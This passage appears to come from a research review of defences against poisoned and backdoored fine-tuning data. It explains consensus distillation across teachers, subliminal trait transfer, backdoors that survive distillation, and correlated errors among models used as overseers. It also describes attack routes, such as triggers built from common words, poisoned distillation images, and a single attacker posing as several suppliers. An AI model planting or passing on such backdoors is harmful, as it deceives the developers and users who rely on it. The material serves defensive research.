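The basic experiment already includes a strict content filter, since only numbers reach the student. The signal is in a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Ignoring those positions during training mostly prevents the transfer, but a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for would have trouble finding them. Testing the student for the teacher's exact trait may also miss the transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference for something similar instead.

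Ordinary poison can also be hard to judge one example at a time. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to teach a backdoor on its own but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples pair inputs that lack the trigger with normal answers, which helps the model learn that the trigger causes the abnormal ones. Adding clean data can therefore sometimes strengthen a backdoor, which is a risk for defences such as TCD that try to outnumber the poison.

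Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested several filters on innocent-looking conversations designed to make a model reveal other users' training questions. The best filter missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means catching every poisoned example with no false alarms.

### Writing new answers by consensus

*Defense via Consensus* describes Multi-Source Consensus Distillation (MSCD), a method that doesn't need to identify bad examples. It is meant for a developer who gets data for the same task from several suppliers and knows which supplier provided each example. The guarantees for partitioned data assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples, but MSCD allows for a malicious supplier that corrupts everything it sends. It assumes instead that more suppliers teach the useful skill than teach any one unwanted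 trait.

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model, a teacher, on each supplier's data.
2. Keep the prompts from all the datasets and discard the responses.
3. Have the teachers write new responses together, one token at a time, under a consensus rule.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the new responses.

The teachers never learn from one another, so MSCD is a one-way relative of co-training.

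Averaging the teachers' predictions would let too much through. If one teacher raises a token's probability from 10% to 20% and another leaves it at 10%, the average is 15%, which keeps half of the increase. The simplest rule in MSCD takes the minimum instead:

score(v) = min(π₁(v), π₂(v), …)

where πᵢ(v) is the probability that teacher i gives to token v. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose one teacher starts its reply with "Eagle" 90% of the time and "Regular" 10% of the time, while another starts with "Topaz" 90% of the time and "Regular" 10%. Only "Regular" has a minimum above zero, so the reply starts with "Regular".

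The second, base-relative rule compares each teacher with the base model. If all the teachers change a token's probability in the same direction, the rule applies the smallest of their changes. Otherwise it keeps the base model's probability. In one example, the base model gives a token 30%, one teacher raises this to 92% and the other cuts it to 5%. The minimum rule gives the token 38% after rescaling, while the base-relative rule returns it to 30%.

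Neither rule removes every trace of a trait. Suppose the base model names dogs 80% of the time, pandas 10% and eagles 10%. One teacher raises pandas to 60%, the other raises eagles to 60%, and both cut dogs to 30%. The teachers agree only on naming dogs less often. After rescaling, both rules give pandas and eagles 20% each, twice their original share.

### Jokes, animals and medical advice

The first test used two teachers made from Qwen3-8B. Both learned to end every response with a joke, which represented the useful skill. One also learned to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". A student trained on responses generated with the minimum rule ended 94.1% of its responses with a joke and used neither prefix in 320 attempts.

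The second test replaced the prefixes with subliminal preferences for pandas and eagles, taught through filtered lists of numbers. This time the student learned from the base-relative rule, and it kept the joke in 86.2% of responses. It named pandas in 5.2% of its answers and eagles in 19.6%, compared with 4.6% and 19.8% for the base model. Subliminal learning works best when student and teacher share a base model, as the student did with both teachers here, so the consensus responses evidently carried little of either preference.

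The consensus rule also worked on larger models when the preferences came from instructions rather than fine-tuning. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the individual models named their favourite animal 64 to 75 percentage points more often than the base model did, and the base-relative rule reduced this excess to 2.3 points. On Kimi K2.6, the excess was 34 to 41 points, and the rule reduced it to 1.5. These tests did not include training a student model.

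In a more practical test, four teachers made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained to recognise what a user wants from a voice assistant. They were also trained on answers to the same 7,049 medical questions, with harmful answers for some teachers and sound answers for the others. Tested individually, the teachers trained on harmful answers gave bad advice 49% to 58% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the others and about 1% for the base model.

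The table shows how often each method gave bad advice as more teachers learned to give it. The three-of-four rule uses the third-highest of the teachers' probabilities for a token, so three teachers are enough to support it. The student learned from the base-relative rule.

| Harmful teachers | One model, pooled data | Averaged weights | Three-of-four rule | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule | Student |
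|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 21.3% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 23.8% | 23.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 3 of 4 | 42.5% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

Each figure comes from 80 responses to 16 questions, so small differences mean little. The base-relative rule stayed at or below 5% even with three harmful teachers, because one sound teacher is enough to block a change. The three-of-four rule failed once three teachers agreed on the harmful advice. No test used four harmful teachers, but the base-relative rule would then accept their advice as the consensus. This rule also depends on a sound base model, because it returns to that model's answers whenever the teachers disagree.

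### What consensus costs

The students in the medical test kept almost all of the useful skill. They correctly identified the user's intent in 86.4% to 87.5% of cases, compared with 85.3% to 87.2% for individual teachers and 65.8% for the base model. Students trained with the base-relative rule were slightly worse at extracting details from a request, with F1 scores of 71% to 72%, compared with 73% and 74% for two of the individual teachers.

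The decline was larger in an experiment with six teachers, all of which had learned to end answers with a joke and five of which had also learned to give harmful medical advice. Under the base-relative rule, 1.6% of medical answers were harmful and 78% ended with a joke. For the student trained on the rule's responses, the figures were 3.8% and 63%. For a single model trained on all the data, they were 8.8% and 88%. The model and judge versions were not fully matched between the rule and the student, so training on the responses may not explain the whole decline.

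Requiring unanimity also allows one teacher to block a useful skill. When only three of four teachers had learned to add jokes, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 responses, while the three-of-four rule produced 104. A malicious supplier could presumably exploit this by leaving out whatever the developer wants to teach. Lowering the number of teachers that must agree solves that problem but makes it easier for several malicious suppliers to pass on a shared trait.

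Teachers can also agree on a behaviour but express it differently. When one introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only five of 128 responses. Comparing the meaning of short continuations before applying the rule raised this to 111. Real datasets from separate suppliers would probably differ in more complicated ways. In the medical test, the harmful teachers all used the same data and differed only in their random seeds, and the same was true of the sound teachers.

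An older approach requires the teachers to agree on a whole response and gives no answer if they don't. With only one teacher assumed to be safe, it answered one or two of the 80 medical requests. MSCD checks each token instead, so it can drop a disputed phrase and continue.

*Defense via Consensus* does not test suppliers that adapt their data to the consensus rule. One attacker could also pose as several suppliers and so create the agreement the method relies on.

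There seem to be few other tests from 2026 in which models screen poisoned fine-tuning data for one another. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) adapts Co-teaching and JoCoR to models that answer questions about images, but it addresses corrupted data rather than deliberate attacks. Two newer filters target deliberate attacks but do not use co-training. *TraceGuard* (2026) ranks examples by several features of the data and looks for those that rank high on more than one. *GradSentry* (2026) examines gradients, the changes each example would make to the model.

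### A clean student from seven backdoored teachers

MSCD needs no trusted examples, but its rules work only if some teachers lack the unwanted trait. In *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025) considered a developer who buys seven image classifiers, all backdoored. Each supplier poisoned 1% of its data with its own trigger, and all the triggers had the same target class.

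The developer averages the seven models' scores for each image in a small trusted set. An intermediate model learns from these averages and from the correct labels, then trains a smaller student on the same images. The trusted set was a tenth of the training split, about 4,800 images for MNIST and 4,000 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Measure | Clean model | Individual teachers | Majority vote | Intermediate model | Student |
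|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Attack success rate | 0.0% | about 100% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MNIST | Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.4–99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | 2.9% | 76–99.5% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 85.3% | 73–79% | 83.1% | 68.6% | 66.8% |

The method worked well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the student was no safer than a simple majority vote among the seven teachers and was 16 percentage points less accurate. The vote did well because the triggers were mostly different, so a trigger that worked on one model often failed on the others. If all seven suppliers had used the same trigger, a vote would probably have given the attacker's answer nearly every time.

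The trusted images may account for much of the student's protection, as images without triggers did in the earlier self-training experiments. Heydari and colleagues did not compare their student with a model trained only on the trusted images with correct labels. Such a model would contain no backdoor, so the comparison would show what the seven teachers added.

The images used for distillation must be clean, even if the teacher is. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) gave a student a strong backdoor by poisoning only the images on which a clean teacher trained it. The attacker added a trigger to each image and altered the image so that the teacher gave it the wrong label the attacker wanted. The student then learned to associate the trigger with that label. MSCD might have a similar weakness, because it reuses prompts from every supplier, including malicious ones.

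A backdoored teacher can also pass on its backdoor through clean text if the attacker designs the trigger for this. Most earlier backdoors in language models did not survive distillation because their trigger words were rare in ordinary text. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, built triggers from several common words, each of which often appears without the others in the student's training text.

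### How often language models make the same mistake

Models from different developers make many of the same ordinary errors, so using them as teachers may not make the teachers independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

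Similar results hold outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas the typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimated that 17 models answering questions about images were together equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

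Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote or other method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%, which shows that measuring pairs can understate how often a whole group fails together.

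Models from different families do differ more, but not by much. The table shows the correlation between their errors.

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

A supplier's name is also an unreliable guide to whether models make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

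More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found. On the 71-model leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than other pairs, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with a rise of five to six points in that agreement. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer or architecture mattered more.

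### Choosing teachers

More accurate teachers can still be the better choice when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for shared error, both accept 8.8% of false claims. If two better models each accept 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, both accept only 5.5%. The better pair passes on fewer wrong answers, although its models share 55% of their errors, compared with 44% for the first pair. Both of these shares are well above the 25% at which Wang and Zhou's guarantee for co-training stops applying.

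Gorbett and colleagues found that the rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so a developer would do better to measure it on the actual task than to rely on mixing brands. Choosing models for measured diversity may still not help much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 200 groups chosen this way with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference could be due to chance.

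These studies measured ordinary mistakes, so they may be weak evidence about a backdoor that two teachers pick up from the same web pages. About 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create one. To guard against poison, a developer needs to know where each teacher's data came from, including the data used to train its base model.

Using different base models should reduce subliminal learning, but MSCD can't easily do this. Its base-relative rule measures each teacher's changes from a shared base, and both of its rules compare probabilities token by token, so the teachers need the same vocabulary. Combining teachers with different bases would require another method, such as comparing complete answers.

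Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without correct labels. The developer asks two models to judge two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. But the check would miss a backdoor that makes both models reverse their answers, because accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one is still consistent.
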